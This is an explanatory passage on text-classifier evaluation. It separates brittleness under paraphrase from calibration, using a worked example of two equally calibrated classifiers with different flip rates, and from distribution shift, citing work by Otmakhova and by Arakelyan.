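Brittleness is also separate from calibration, which is how well a classifier's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose two classifiers each choose between two labels and always give the chosen label a probability of 0.75, and each item has two wordings. The first classifier is right on both wordings of 75% of items and wrong on both wordings of the rest. The second is right on both wordings of half the items and on one wording of the other half. Both are right 75% of the time and so are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a flip rate of 0% and the second has a flip rate of 50%.

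A low brittleness score does not show that a classifier will perform well under distribution shift, when inputs come from a different source than the training data. A classifier trained on film reviews could give the same answer to every paraphrase of a restaurant review and still be wrong, perhaps because it had learned that "cold" describes a distant performance and not a badly served meal. Measuring the effect of distribution shift usually means comparing accuracy on two sets of different items, whereas measuring brittleness means comparing versions of the same item. The two can overlap. Otmakhova and colleagues classify their edits as covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct label for a given input does not. The classifiers that Arakelyan and colleagues tested also flipped more often on datasets they had not trained on.
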